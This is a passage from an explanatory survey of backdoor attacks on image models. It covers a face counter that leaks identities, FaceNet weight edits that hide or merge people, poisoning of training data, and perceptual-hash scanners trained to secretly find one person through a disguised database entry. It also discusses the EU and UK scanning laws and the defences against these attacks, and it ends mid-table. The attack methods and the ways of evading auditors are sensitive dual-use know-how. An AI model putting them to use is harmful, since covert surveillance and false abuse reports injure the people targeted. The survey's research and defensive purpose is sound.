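They used PIPA, a collection of photos of 2,356 people from public Flickr albums. They cropped each photo to a square containing all the tagged faces and labelled it with the number of faces, from "1" to "5 or more". This gave them 22,424 training photos and 2,444 test photos, with the same people in both sets. They took a network that already recognised everyday objects and fine-tuned it to count the faces.

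For the backdoor, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov randomly chose four people who each appeared in more than 90 photos. The trigger was a single turned-off pixel. Their attack code ran inside the loss calculation, where it turned off that pixel in copies of the training photos, replaced the count with a label for the person, and automatically balanced the two tasks. The code has to identify who is in each training photo, and they suggest that it could do this by reading the photo's metadata or running its own face classifier.

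The backdoor lowered counting accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.9%. Accuracy at identifying the four people rose from 4% to 62%.

### How a count can carry a name

The backdoored model still has only five possible outputs, but the trigger changes what they mean. The attacker's code might look like this:

| Output | Ordinary photo | Photo with the pixel turned off |
|---|---|---|
| "1" | One face | None of the four |
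| "2" | Two faces | Person A |
| "3" | Three faces | Person B |
| "4" | Four faces | Person C |
| "5 or more" | Five or more faces | Person D |

Someone who sees only the published counts, for example on an attendance dashboard, can work out the names if they know this code and which photos had the trigger. Five outputs are enough to encode four names and "none of them". If two of the four people appear in the same photo, the model can report only one. A model with 100 outputs, like the one that read two-digit numbers, could in principle distinguish 99 people.

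This version needs an altered photo because an output of "3" could otherwise mean either three faces or person B.

This requirement limits the attack's usefulness, because anyone who can alter a photo can usually also copy it and run ordinary face recognition on the copy. The backdoor would mainly help an attacker who can mark photos and see the counts but can't get the photos out of the building.

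The 62% is meaningful only as a result for photos of the four people, which is how Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe it. More than 22,000 of the training photos showed none of the four, so a model that always answered "none of them" would be right about 98% of the time on a similar mix of photos. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report how often the model named one of the four when shown somebody else.

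They consider 62% high for a network that was not designed for identification. A model that Song and Shmatikov openly trained to identify people from PIPA photos was right 77.34% of the time, although it had many more people to choose from and was given only images of their heads. Song and Shmatikov could also often tell from that model's features whether two heads came from the same photo, which suggests that the features captured details such as lighting. The face counter's features may also have captured such details, so some of its success could come from the settings in which the four people were photographed.

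### Hiding a second answer in the score

A model can leak a second answer without an altered photo if it publishes a score instead of a single label. Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021), in *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, consider a company that provides a classifier and sees only the scores it produces. In their simplest construction, the company combines two classifiers. Let $z_y$ be 1 if the person is smiling and 0 if not, and let $z_s$ be 1 if the person has some attribute the company secretly wants to know. The model then reports

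$$\hat{y} = 0.8\,z_y + 0.2\,z_s$$

The score can be 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. The user reads 0.2 as a low probability of smiling and 0.8 as a high one, and both readings are correct. The company can also tell from the exact value whether the person has the secret attribute.

Users who inspect the model could find two separate classifiers suspicious, so Malekzadeh and colleagues also trained single networks of standard design to do both jobs. In one experiment, the score from a smile detector revealed whether the person was white. The second task runs on every photo without a trigger, so this is not a backdoor in the sense used here. The researchers tested attributes such as race rather than identity, but whether a photo shows a particular person is also a yes-or-no attribute. Users of the smile detector could prevent the leak by releasing only the final answer, "smiling" or "not smiling".

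### Making face recognition fail for a chosen person

An attacker might instead want a model *not* to recognise someone. Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, did this to FaceNet, a widely used face recognition model, by editing the weights of its last layer. The trigger is the person's own face, so nobody has to alter a photo or wear anything.

FaceNet has to work for people who were not in its training data, so it compares pictures instead of choosing from a list of names. It turns each picture into 512 features, which form an arrow in 512-dimensional space. Two pictures match if the angle between their arrows is below a threshold. Arrows from pictures of the same person lie in a fairly narrow cone, and the cones of different people are nearly perpendicular.

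The edit removes one direction from this space. If $x$ is an arrow of length 1 pointing along the middle of the target's cone, each arrow $v$ becomes

$$P_x v = v - (v \cdot x)\,x$$

Suppose two pictures of the target give the arrows $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, and $x$ is the first direction. The angle between the arrows is about 50 degrees. The edit sets the first number, which the arrows have in common, to zero. This leaves only their differences, $(0, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0.6)$, which are 90 degrees apart, as if the pictures showed two different people.

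Other people's arrows barely change, because they have almost no component along $x$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between two pictures of another person before the edit and $\theta'$ the angle afterwards. If both arrows lean towards $x$ by an angle $\varphi$ from the perpendicular, then

$$1 - \cos\theta' = \frac{1 - \cos\theta}{\cos^2\varphi}$$

For a random person in 512 dimensions, $\cos^2\varphi$ averages 511/512, so the quantity on the left grows by about 0.2%. It grows by a third for someone who resembles the target so closely that their vector leans 30 degrees towards $x$. The edit could therefore affect the target's relatives or lookalikes more than other people. Zehavi and colleagues did not test this separately.

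They tried the edit on ten celebrities, one at a time. The model then failed to match two pictures of the targeted celebrity in 97.02% to 98.31% of cases. Its accuracy on other people stayed between 99.25% and 99.38%, compared with 99.35% before the edit. When they edited one model to target all ten celebrities, the failure rates were still at least 96.39%, and accuracy on other people fell to 98.87%, which is about 68 mistakes instead of 39 on their test of 6,000 pairs of pictures.

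Such a backdoor would mainly serve to keep a person out of the results when cameras search a crowd, or to stop a system from linking sightings of that person in different streets. It would inconvenience that person at an automatic passport gate, where a failed match would probably send them to a human officer.

### Making two people look the same

A similar edit makes the model confuse two people. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ point along the middle of the two people's cones, removing the direction $x_1 - x_2$ moves both cones to the same place. This also widens the merged cone, so some pictures may end up too far apart to match. Zehavi and colleagues correct for this by stretching the space along the merged cone, which narrows it again.

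After this edit, the model classified pictures of Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person 98.47% of the time. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems* (2023), reported 91.51% for this pair. Randomly chosen pairs of people were somewhat harder to merge than this pair, so an obvious difference in appearance does not protect against the attack.

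The next table shows average results for randomly chosen targets. Zehavi and colleagues used two versions of FaceNet, trained on different collections of faces. They measured accuracy on a standard test and on a harder one in which the non-matching pairs are people who look alike.

| FaceNet trained on | Test | Accuracy before either edit | Target's pictures fail to match | Two targets' pictures match |
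|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | Standard | 99.35% | 97.41% | 94.82% |
| VGGFace2 | Lookalikes | 94.85% | 99.48% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Standard | 98.30% | 97.67% | 89.73% |
| CASIA-WebFace | Lookalikes | 92.75% | 99.53% | 67.52% |

Neither edit changed accuracy on other people by more than 0.2 points. The choice of test also affects how well the attacks work, because Zehavi and colleagues used the same test to set the matching threshold. Separating lookalikes requires a stricter threshold, which accepts only smaller angles as matches. This makes it easier to hide one person but harder to merge two, so an operator can weaken the merging attack by choosing a stricter threshold.

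A defender can check for the basic edit, because it leaves the last layer's weights unable to produce vectors in the missing direction. But Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version that passes this check.

### Some people are easier to target than others

The attacks on FaceNet's last layer worked on nearly everyone, but results varied much more when Unnervik (2024) poisoned the training data. *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik's doctoral thesis, describes training FaceNet on nearly 500,000 pictures of 10,575 celebrities, with the data poisoned so that the model would mistake one person, the impostor, for another, the victim. The trigger was a checkerboard pasted on the impostor's cheek.

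Unnervik chose 16 people and trained 240 models to cover every combination of impostor and victim. An attack counted as successful only if the model was at least 80% accurate overall, identified the impostor with the checkerboard as the victim at least 80% of the time, and still recognised each of them at least 80% of the time in normal pictures. The last condition is stricter than in most studies. Unnervik found that a model could completely lose the ability to recognise the impostor or the victim without its overall accuracy changing noticeably, because each is one of more than ten thousand people.

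By this standard, 94 of the 240 attacks (39%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0% to 73.3% depending on the victim, and from 6.7% to 60% depending on the impostor. Each person played each role only 15 times, so these percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a range as wide as the one across victims.

The number of pictures of a person seems to affect how well an attack works. Attacks worked best on people with about 100 pictures, and less well on those with far fewer or far more. This could also explain an apparent effect of race. Attacks in which both people were Black succeeded 91.7% of the time, much more often than other combinations. But the four Black celebrities had between 134 and 492 pictures each, compared with an average of about 50 in the collection. Trigger size also mattered. In a smaller test, 10 of 12 attacks with medium-sized triggers succeeded, but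 only 1 of 8 with small ones.

Other results suggest that the difficulty depends on what the attacker wants. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, found that attacks designed for a fixed list of names work poorly on systems that must handle new people, and proposed a loss function to overcome this. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reached success rates of up to 100% on such systems using only poisoned data. Their attack makes any two people match if both wear the trigger, so the network can compare the patterns and ignore the faces. It requires an accomplice to register with the system while wearing the trigger. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to avoid needing an accomplice by making a face with the trigger match many ordinary people, but the success rate never exceeded 15.2%.

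### What recognising someone in "any photo" requires

Zehavi and colleagues write that their backdoor works on any natural image of the target. In their tests on celebrity photos, the system failed to match 98% of pairs but still matched the other 2%. At that rate, if cameras photograph the target 20 times, about four of the 190 possible pairs would match. A system with many pictures of the same person therefore has a fair chance of linking some of them.

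The attacker also needs reference pictures. Zehavi and colleagues used nine tenths of each target's pictures to plant the backdoor and tested it on the rest, which came from the same collection. The four people in the face-counting experiment had more than 90 photos each. These experiments are little evidence of whether the attack would work on a private person with five photos online, or on someone whose appearance has changed since the attacker collected the pictures.

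Pose and image quality matter even before the model compares faces. A complete system first finds the face, rotates and crops it to a standard position, and often checks that it belongs to a live person and not a printed photo. Le Roux and colleagues measured how many attacks still work after all these steps. In one system, a backdoor in the comparison model worked up to 97.8% of the time on faces that reached it, but at most 71.3% of the time overall. With small patches as triggers, only about 20% of the faces passed the liveness check. An unaltered face should pass this check more often than one with a pattern on it, but a blurred face or one turned away from the camera may never reach the comparison.

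Poor alignment can also cause false matches. Le Roux and colleagues backdoored a face detector to misplace the eyes, nose and mouth by 30 degrees when the trigger was present. Although they had not tampered with the comparison model, up to 93.4% of pairs of different people with the trigger passed every step and matched. They suggest this happens because the later networks saw nothing like these badly aligned faces in training.

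When a model searches for one person among many, false matches can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a million photos include 100 of the target, and the model recognises 98% of those but wrongly flags one in every thousand photos of other people. It would find 98 photos of the target and about 1,000 of strangers, so fewer than one in ten matches would be right. For about half to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 photos of other people. A stricter threshold would reduce false matches, but the model would then miss more photos of the target, especially dark, blurred or side-on ones.

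## Scanning phones for abuse images: a hidden search for one person

A backdoor that recognises one person is most useful to someone who can run the model on millions of other people's photographs. Proposals to search phones for images of child sexual abuse would put a suitable model on billions of devices. Its stated purpose would be to recognise copies of known abuse images. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) trained a version that also recognises one chosen person. A scanning system built on it would report that person's ordinary photographs as abuse material.

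### Matching pictures by their hashes

Organisations such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keep lists of known abuse images. Storing or sharing these images is a crime in many countries, so a company that wants to check its users' pictures against such a list uses a *hash* of each listed image, a short code computed from the picture, instead of the image itself.

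An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so resizing a picture would be enough to evade a scanner that relied on one. A *perceptual hash* changes only a little when the picture changes a little. Apple's perceptual hash, NeuralHash, gives each picture a 96-bit code. Suppose a resized copy of a listed image differs from the original in 4 bits. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 48, as two random codes would, so a scanner could safely treat any pair that differs in fewer than 10 bits as copies.

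More generally, let $H$ be the hashing algorithm, $D$ the database of hashes and $f$ a measure of the distance between two hashes. The scanner flags a picture $X$ if

$$f(H(X),\, d_i) < T \quad \text{for at least one entry } d_i \text{ in } D$$

Raising the threshold $T$ catches more heavily edited copies, but also more pictures that merely happen to have a similar hash.

Older algorithms such as Facebook's PDQ compute the hash by fixed rules. Many newer ones, including NeuralHash, use a neural network, which makes them much better at finding edited copies. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and its developer trains it to give copies of the same picture similar lists. Whoever trains the network therefore decides which pictures get similar lists, and could include pictures that are not copies.

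### Moving the search onto the phone

Platforms already run perceptual hashing on their own servers. They can't do this with end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and the recipient can read. *Client-side scanning* instead checks the picture on the user's phone before the phone encrypts it.

Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) describe the usual design in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*. The phone hashes each picture and compares the hash with the database. If there is a match, the system sends the unencrypted picture to a human reviewer, because every perceptual hash produces some false matches. The service provider can then close the account and report the user to the police.

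The attacker in Jain and colleagues' study supplies the hashing network, for example under a government mandate, and sets the threshold. The attacker also has about 100 photographs of the target, can add a few pictures to the database and receives the pictures the system flags. Outside organisations may inspect the database, so any added picture has to look like an abuse image.

Few attackers besides a state agency could have this much power. Jain and colleagues consider such an attacker realistic because proposed laws would allow official bodies to supply the detection tools and host the database.

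### Training one network for two jobs

Jain and colleagues started from the design that won a 2021 Facebook competition for detecting copied images. It learns from pairs of pictures. If the hashes of two pictures are a distance $d$ apart, the loss for that pair is

$$\ell = \begin{cases} \max(0,\; d - m_p) & \text{if the pictures have the same label} \\ \max(0,\; m_n - d) & \text{if they have different labels} \end{cases}$$

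The first line pulls pictures with the same label together until they are within a distance $m_p$ of each other. The second separates all other pairs until they are at least $m_n$ apart.

For the main task, each of a million training pictures has its own label. The training program makes two edited versions of each picture and gives them that picture's label, so the network learns to match only copies of the same picture. The loss on this task is $L_1$.

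The backdoor task uses the same kind of loss, $L_2$, on photographs of people. All photographs of the target share one label, although they are different pictures. Every photograph of anyone else has a label of its own. The network then trains on

$$L = (1-w)\,L_1 + w\,L_2$$

where $w$ sets how much weight the hidden task gets. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's altered loss function returned a similar weighted sum.

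The other people's photographs stop the network from learning too general a rule. If $L_2$ used only the target's photographs, the network could make their hashes similar by giving every face a similar hash, and the target's database entry would then match almost any portrait. Xue and colleagues added counter-examples to their poisoned comments for much the same reason.

Two photographs of the same stranger also get different labels, so the network learns to give them dissimilar hashes. Otherwise it might become a general face recogniser, which an auditor could discover with a few photographs of any celebrity. The training also compares faces with the ordinary pictures from the main task, which keeps the target's hashes different from those of pictures without people.

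Each model took about 30 hours to train on two graphics processors, so Jain and colleagues couldn't search widely for better settings. They therefore regard their results as a lower limit on what a government could achieve.

### How well it found the target

Jain and colleagues chose ten people at random from VGGFace2, the face collection used to train one of the FaceNet models that Zehavi and colleagues edited. They removed about 660,000 near-duplicates from the collection so that the test photographs would not be copies of training photographs. They then trained one model for each target, and ten others only to detect copies. The table gives the medians.

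| Measure | Honest models | Models with the hidden task |
|---|---|---|
| Copy-detection score (out of 100) | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| Edited copies found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| New photographs of the target matched | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| False matches per million photographs of other people | 5.7 | 82.7 |

The copy-detection score measures how well a model separates copies from other pairs across all thresholds. The hidden task lowered it by 0.2 points, less than the variation among the models without the hidden task.

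Results varied considerably between the ten targets, with the middle half spanning about 18 percentage points. The backdoored models did not learn to recognise anyone else. When Jain and colleagues searched for other people in the same way, these models typically matched 0.5% of those people's new photographs, compared with 1.1% for models without a backdoor.

The attack is less effective with fewer training photographs of the target. The match rate was 62.3% with 75 photographs instead of 100, 54.3% with 50, and 34.7% with 25. A single model could search for all ten people at once, but it matched only 51.3% of their new photographs. The extra targets did not make it worse at detecting copies, with a copy-detection score of 59.7.

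Setting a stricter threshold barely weakens the hidden search, though it did weaken Zehavi and colleagues' merging of two faces. At the strictest threshold that Jain and colleagues tested, the share of edited copies found dropped from 49.3% to 32.3%, while the share of the target's photographs matched dropped only from 67.2% to 65.5%. The training had packed the target's hashes so closely together that most of them still fell within the stricter limit.

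### One disguised entry in the database

A photograph of the target produces a report only if the database contains a similar hash, so the attacker has to tamper with both the network and the database. Someone who inspects only one of them sees just part of the backdoor.

Adding 100 photographs of a person to a collection of abuse images would expose the plan. Jain and colleagues found that a single entry, the average of the photographs' hashes, worked almost as well as all 100. They then used an existing technique to alter an unrelated picture so that it had this average hash but still looked like the original.

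The experiment used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. In one example, altering the dog photograph reduced the distance between its hash and the target's from 1.34 to 0.00, on a scale where hashes with nothing in common are about 1.41 apart. Across the ten targets, the altered pictures scored 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure of similarity to the originals. With the altered picture as the database entry, the system still matched 67.2% of new photographs of the target.

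A new holiday photograph of the target would therefore match an entry in the illegal-image database, and the phone would report it as abuse material. The report would name the sender, who might be a friend or relative. If each photograph had an independent 67% chance of a match, three would give a 96% chance of at least one report.

Jain and colleagues assume a system that reports every match. Apple's published design required about 30 matches from one account before anyone could open the pictures. Under that rule, the attacker would have to wait until one account had uploaded about 45 photographs of the target.

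### False matches on a messaging service

A rate of 82.7 false matches per million sounds low, but messaging services carry a huge number of pictures. Jain and colleagues cite a figure of 4.5 billion images a day on encrypted platforms, based on announcements by WhatsApp that are now several years old. They also note that about 17% of the photographs in ImageNet contain faces. If the same share applies to messages, the expected number of false matches per day is

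$$4.5 \times 10^9 \times 0.17 \times \frac{82.7}{10^6} \approx 63{,}000$$

If people sent 100 photographs of the target in one day, the system would find about 67 of them, so only about one in 940 matches would be correct. The paper reports a median precision of 48%, but the target's photographs were far more common in its test collection than they would be among everyone's messages.

Despite these errors, the attacker could find the right pictures by running ordinary face recognition on the flagged ones. The errors would matter more to the people in the other 63,000 photographs, because a stranger would see each picture decrypted and marked as suspected child abuse.

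The true number could be much lower. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues ran the whole scanning system on 1.4 million ImageNet pictures, with a database of a million images. Adding the target's 100 photographs to the database raised the median number of false matches per million from 2,774.0 to 2,774.3, which would mean only about 1,400 extra false matches a day. Faces in ImageNet are often small or in the background, whereas VGGFace2 consists of pictures of particular people. The pictures people send each other probably fall somewhere in between.

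The system without the backdoor made 2,873 false matches per million in this test, slightly more than the backdoored one. Jain and colleagues conclude that the hidden task would not raise suspicion by increasing the number of reports.

But at the honest system's rate, 4.5 billion pictures would produce about 13 million false reports a day, which no organisation could review. A real system would need a far stricter threshold, and the hidden matches would then make up a larger share of the total. The hidden matches would also all be to the same database entry, so a provider that counted matches per entry could notice that one entry kept matching portraits of similar-looking people.

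### What an auditor could find

An auditor who has photographs of the target can detect the hidden task, because the system flags those photographs far more often than photographs of other people. Jain and colleagues do not claim otherwise, but it is difficult for an auditor to know whose photographs to try.

They argue that an auditor without this knowledge would find nothing odd, because the network does not react to faces in general. They also compared by eye the network's internal activity for pictures with and without faces and noticed no difference, though a statistical test might still find one.

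An auditor who has a copy of the network but not the database can still check whether it targets a particular person, by hashing several photographs of that person and seeing whether the hashes are unusually close together. Repeating this for thousands of politicians, journalists and activists whose photographs are public would take little computation, but it would not protect private people whom nobody thought to check.

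Another option is to go back to hashing by fixed rules. Jain and colleagues believe this would make a hidden task harder to build, though not impossible. It would also make the scanner worse at finding abuse images, possibly with millions more false matches.

### Watching a place

Hooda and colleagues showed that an attacker can misuse a scanning system by poisoning only its database, without changing the hashing algorithm. Their target was a place rather than a person. Because the attack does not alter a neural network, it is not strictly a backdoor.

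One example is a room in an art gallery, where visitors photograph the paintings and each other, and their phones check every picture. If the database contains entries that match views of the room, the system sends the matching photographs to the attacker, almost as if the attacker had installed a camera there. Some systems also report who took each picture.

The attacker photographs the room in advance, groups the hashes of these photographs and picks a few that represent the rest. As in Jain and colleagues' attack, the attacker then submits pictures that look illegal to the curators but have the chosen hashes. Hooda and colleagues tested this on PDQ and NeuralHash, using ImageNet classes to stand in for illegal images. Their photographs of real places came from Instagram and their own cameras. After they poisoned 5% of the database, the system flagged more than 40% of the photographs of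 the chosen place.

Poisoning 5% of the American database would take more than 250,000 entries, since Jain and colleagues report that it has more than 5 million hashes. A large database might need a smaller share, because each entry matches pictures regardless of how many others there are. Algorithms without a backdoor tolerate only small edits, and rotating a picture by 5 degrees changes more than 10% of the bits in both PDQ and NeuralHash. The attacker therefore needs many entries to cover the angles from which visitors might photograph a room. Jain and colleagues' attack uses a single entry, because the network itself is trained to recognise the target across different pictures.

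Hooda and colleagues also found that surveillance becomes easier as the matching becomes more robust. An algorithm that still recognises an abuse image after cropping or rotation will also recognise more photographs of the gallery. Designers can't avoid this trade-off just by changing how tolerant the matching is.

### False accusations

A scanning system could also harm people who are not the target of a hidden search. Researchers have made harmless-looking pictures that several perceptual hashing algorithms confuse with other images. Hooda and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such pictures to frame someone for trafficking in illegal material. The attacker would need to know some of the secret hashes in the database or be able to add new ones.

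Human review should stop most of these accusations, because a reviewer who opens the picture will see that it is harmless. It does not protect against a hidden search for one person, where, in Jain and colleagues' scenario, the attacker gets the photograph through the review itself. So it matters a great deal whether the first person to see a flagged picture works for the messaging service, a child-protection charity or the agency that supplied the software.

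### The argument over scanning

The best-known case against client-side scanning is *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and other security researchers. They argue that scanning amounts to bulk interception on every device. Police normally need a reason to search a particular person, whereas a scanner searches everyone all the time. The paper also warns that criminals can evade these systems and that governments can abuse them, for instance by searching for other kinds of content.

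Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then senior technical officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ and its cybersecurity arm, defended client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They found no reason why it could not be safe in many situations. They wanted people to compare specific designs with specific harms to children, instead of judging the technology as a whole.

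Child-protection bodies point to what scanning already achieves on unencrypted services. The Internet Watch Foundation wrote in 2025 that matching known images is effective, is already in use and protects privacy, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament says in *immediate child protection online is essential but epp continues fighting* that up to 99% of reports came from platforms' voluntary searches. EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) adds that such reports are often the only way to uncover abuse.

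These benefits are substantial, and neither attack disproves them. Hooda and colleagues explicitly decline to say that nobody should deploy scanning. Jain and colleagues' result counts against the claim that the risk is small because the software can only find copies of known images. That claim holds for an honest network, which matched about 1% of the target's new photographs, but not for every network that passes the same copy-detection test.

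The result also weakens a common safeguard, used in Apple's plan, of having several organisations vet the hashes. Vetting would make it harder for one government to add a political poster, but it helps less against a disguised entry, because the picture looks like any other abuse image. An attacker would still have to get the picture accepted by each organisation, but the organisations would also need a way to check the network.

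Matching also can't identify new images, because it relies on a list of known ones, and this affects what governments ask for. According to EUbusiness, reports of new material have increased more than 200-fold in three years, driven by the misuse of AI. Finding new images requires a classifier that analyses what a picture shows. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the classifier too, without needing a disguised database entry.

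### Law and deployment in late 2026

Apple came closest to deploying client-side scanning on a large scale. It announced its NeuralHash plan in August 2021 and, as Hooda and colleagues recount, paused it after strong criticism. It dropped the plan in December 2022 (Tsai, 2025, *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*). Apple's Communication Safety feature is meant to keep children from sending and receiving nude pictures, not to catch adults who share abuse images.

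In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would have included scanning encrypted messages on the user's device. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament rejected that part, and so did the member states after years of negotiation. By June 2026, negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) concludes that this probably rules out client-side scanning.

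In the meantime, a temporary law allows providers to scan for abuse material voluntarily. It lapsed on 3 April 2026, but the member states approved its renewal on 23 July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028. The Parliament added an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages, as CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* explains, so the law does not cover apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

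The EPP Group claims that the gap caused up to 55,000 missed reports a day, because platforms could not legally search. But Meister reported in June that some large companies were still scanning, so the true number may be lower.

The permanent law is still unsettled. At least nine governments want providers to be able to search for known images, new images and adults grooming children. The Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved by a judge. Breyer (2026), a longstanding campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning before a vote by the member states on 2 December. The talks then ended without agreement, Lekander (2026) reported on 9 December in *EU’s Chat Control 2.0 talks over mass message scanning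 collapse*.

British law leaves more room for client-side scanning. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages, and it does not exempt encrypted ones. While Parliament was debating the bill, the government said that Ofcom could issue such an order only if a technically feasible method existed and met minimum standards of accuracy. A test of accuracy alone would not reveal the hidden search in Jain and colleagues' network, which detects copies about as well as a network without one.

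Leaving encrypted messages out of European law removes the setting that Jain and colleagues studied, but their attack does not depend on encryption. A provider that scans unencrypted pictures on its own servers could run the same hidden search if its hashing network came from an untrustworthy supplier. The Council's version of the permanent law would also create an EU Centre to process companies' reports and maintain the database of indicators, according to Digital Watch's *EU moves forward on new online child protection rules*. One institution could then have access to the database and the flagged pictures, two of the three things the attacker needs, so it would matter who supplied the third, the hashing network.

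## Finding and removing backdoors

A defender's options depend on what they can access. A developer who trains a model can inspect the training data, someone who downloads a model can examine its weights and behaviour, and an operator can check inputs as they arrive. Researchers designed the earliest methods for image classifiers with small, fixed triggers. Language models are harder to check because they have far more possible inputs and outputs.

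### Looking for poisoned examples in the data

In data poisoned with BadNets' yellow squares, the "speed limit" class contains real speed-limit signs and stop signs with squares on them. The network gives both the same answer for different reasons, so its internal features for the two groups usually differ. Tran, Li and Mądry used this difference in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). Their method takes all the examples with one label, subtracts their average features $\bar r$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the features vary most, known as the top singular vector. An example with features $r_i$ then gets the score

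$$s_i = \bigl((r_i - \bar r)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network.

Suppose a class has 950 clean examples, half with the features $(1, 0)$ and half with $(-1, 0)$, and 50 poisoned ones with $(0, 10)$. The features vary most in the second number, which averages 0.5. If each example's score is its squared distance from that average, the clean examples score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25, so the poison is easy to find. But with 4 poisoned examples and 996 clean ones, the features vary most in the first number, which averages about 0. The clean examples then score 1 and the poisoned ones 0, so a defender who deletes the highest-scoring examples would delete only clean ones.

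Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues proposed the same year, splits the features of each class into two groups. A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while a poisoned one tends to form a large group and a much smaller one. Both methods did well in 2018. Removing the flagged pictures and retraining nearly eliminated simple backdoors on CIFAR-10, and clustering separated marked digits from clean ones almost perfectly.

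Haselhorst, Flek and Mai point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) that such methods require the poisoned training set. The methods can't find Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack in the stored data, because its poisoned examples exist only in memory. Semantic triggers also weaken the assumption that a separate group is suspicious, because cars in a rare colour may form their own group even in clean data.

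### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Someone who has only the finished model can try to work backwards to the trigger, which researchers call trigger inversion. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019). It assumes that a backdoor creates a shortcut to one class, so that changing a few pixels is enough to move any picture into it. For each class $y_t$, the defender uses some clean pictures $x$ to search for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$:

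$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\ \sum_x L\bigl((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,\; y_t\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that pixel to replace, and the pattern supplies the new colours. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The loss $L$ is small when the network puts the altered picture in class $y_t$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small masks.

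Suppose the defender does this for a digit classifier and finds that the mask for "2" has a size of 9, while the others have sizes of 38, 41, 43, 44, 45, 47, 48, 50 and 52. The median of all ten is 44.5, and the median distance from it is 3.5. Wang and colleagues multiply this distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of 5.19 here. The mask for "2" is $35.5/5.19 = 6.8$ units below the median. They treat anything more than 2 units below as suspicious, so the defender would conclude that the network has a backdoor that makes it answer "2". In the original tests, every backdoored network scored above 3 and every clean one below 2.

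Trigger inversion is less reliable when the trigger is large or varies from picture to picture. Warps and sample-specific triggers, for example, have no small patch to find. According to Reese and colleagues, inversion can also fail when several triggers lead to the same class. A backdoor that affects only one group or class of object need not create a shortcut for every picture, which is how BadFair evaded most searches.

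In a 2024 competition, some types of backdoor trigger were much easier to identify than others. The organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet classifier, and 100 people tried to identify the triggers from the competing teams' reconstructions. They chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the method that Reese and colleagues describe, 92% recognised a clownfish patch and 82% a smiley face. For four triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as giving it the texture of wood grain, between 5% and 27% chose correctly.

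### Checking inputs as they arrive

An operator can look for triggers while the model is running, without knowing how the attacker planted the backdoor. STRIP, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), blends each incoming picture with several clean ones and checks whether the network's answer changes. Blending a stop sign with pictures of other signs should make the answers vary. If the stop sign has a trigger that overrides everything else, the network should keep giving the answer the attacker chose.

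STRIP measures this uncertainty with entropy. If the network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

For an ordinary blend with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is about 1.49 bits. For a blend with a strong trigger, the probabilities might be 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, which gives an entropy of only 0.09 bits. The operator averages the entropy over many blends and rejects the input if the average is too low. In the original experiments, fewer than 1% of triggered inputs were accepted when the operator allowed 1% of clean inputs to be wrongly rejected.

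The method works only if the trigger still dominates after blending. In BadNets' all-to-all attack, the model's answer depends on the digit as well as the trigger mark, so blending in another digit should change the answer. Blending can also disrupt a trigger that warps the picture, and the test result then looks like that of an ordinary picture. Semantic triggers pose a similar problem, because a person's face may no longer be recognisable once another face is blended over it.

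### What the TrojAI programme found

Teams that invent detectors choose which attacks to test them on, so their results are hard to compare. IARPA's TrojAI program gave several teams the same models. In each round, the teams received examples of clean and backdoored models, built detectors and submitted them for testing on models they had not seen. IARPA posted the results on a public leaderboard.

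The programme measured detectors mainly by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the best result from trigger inversion in seven rounds.

| Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 0.91 |
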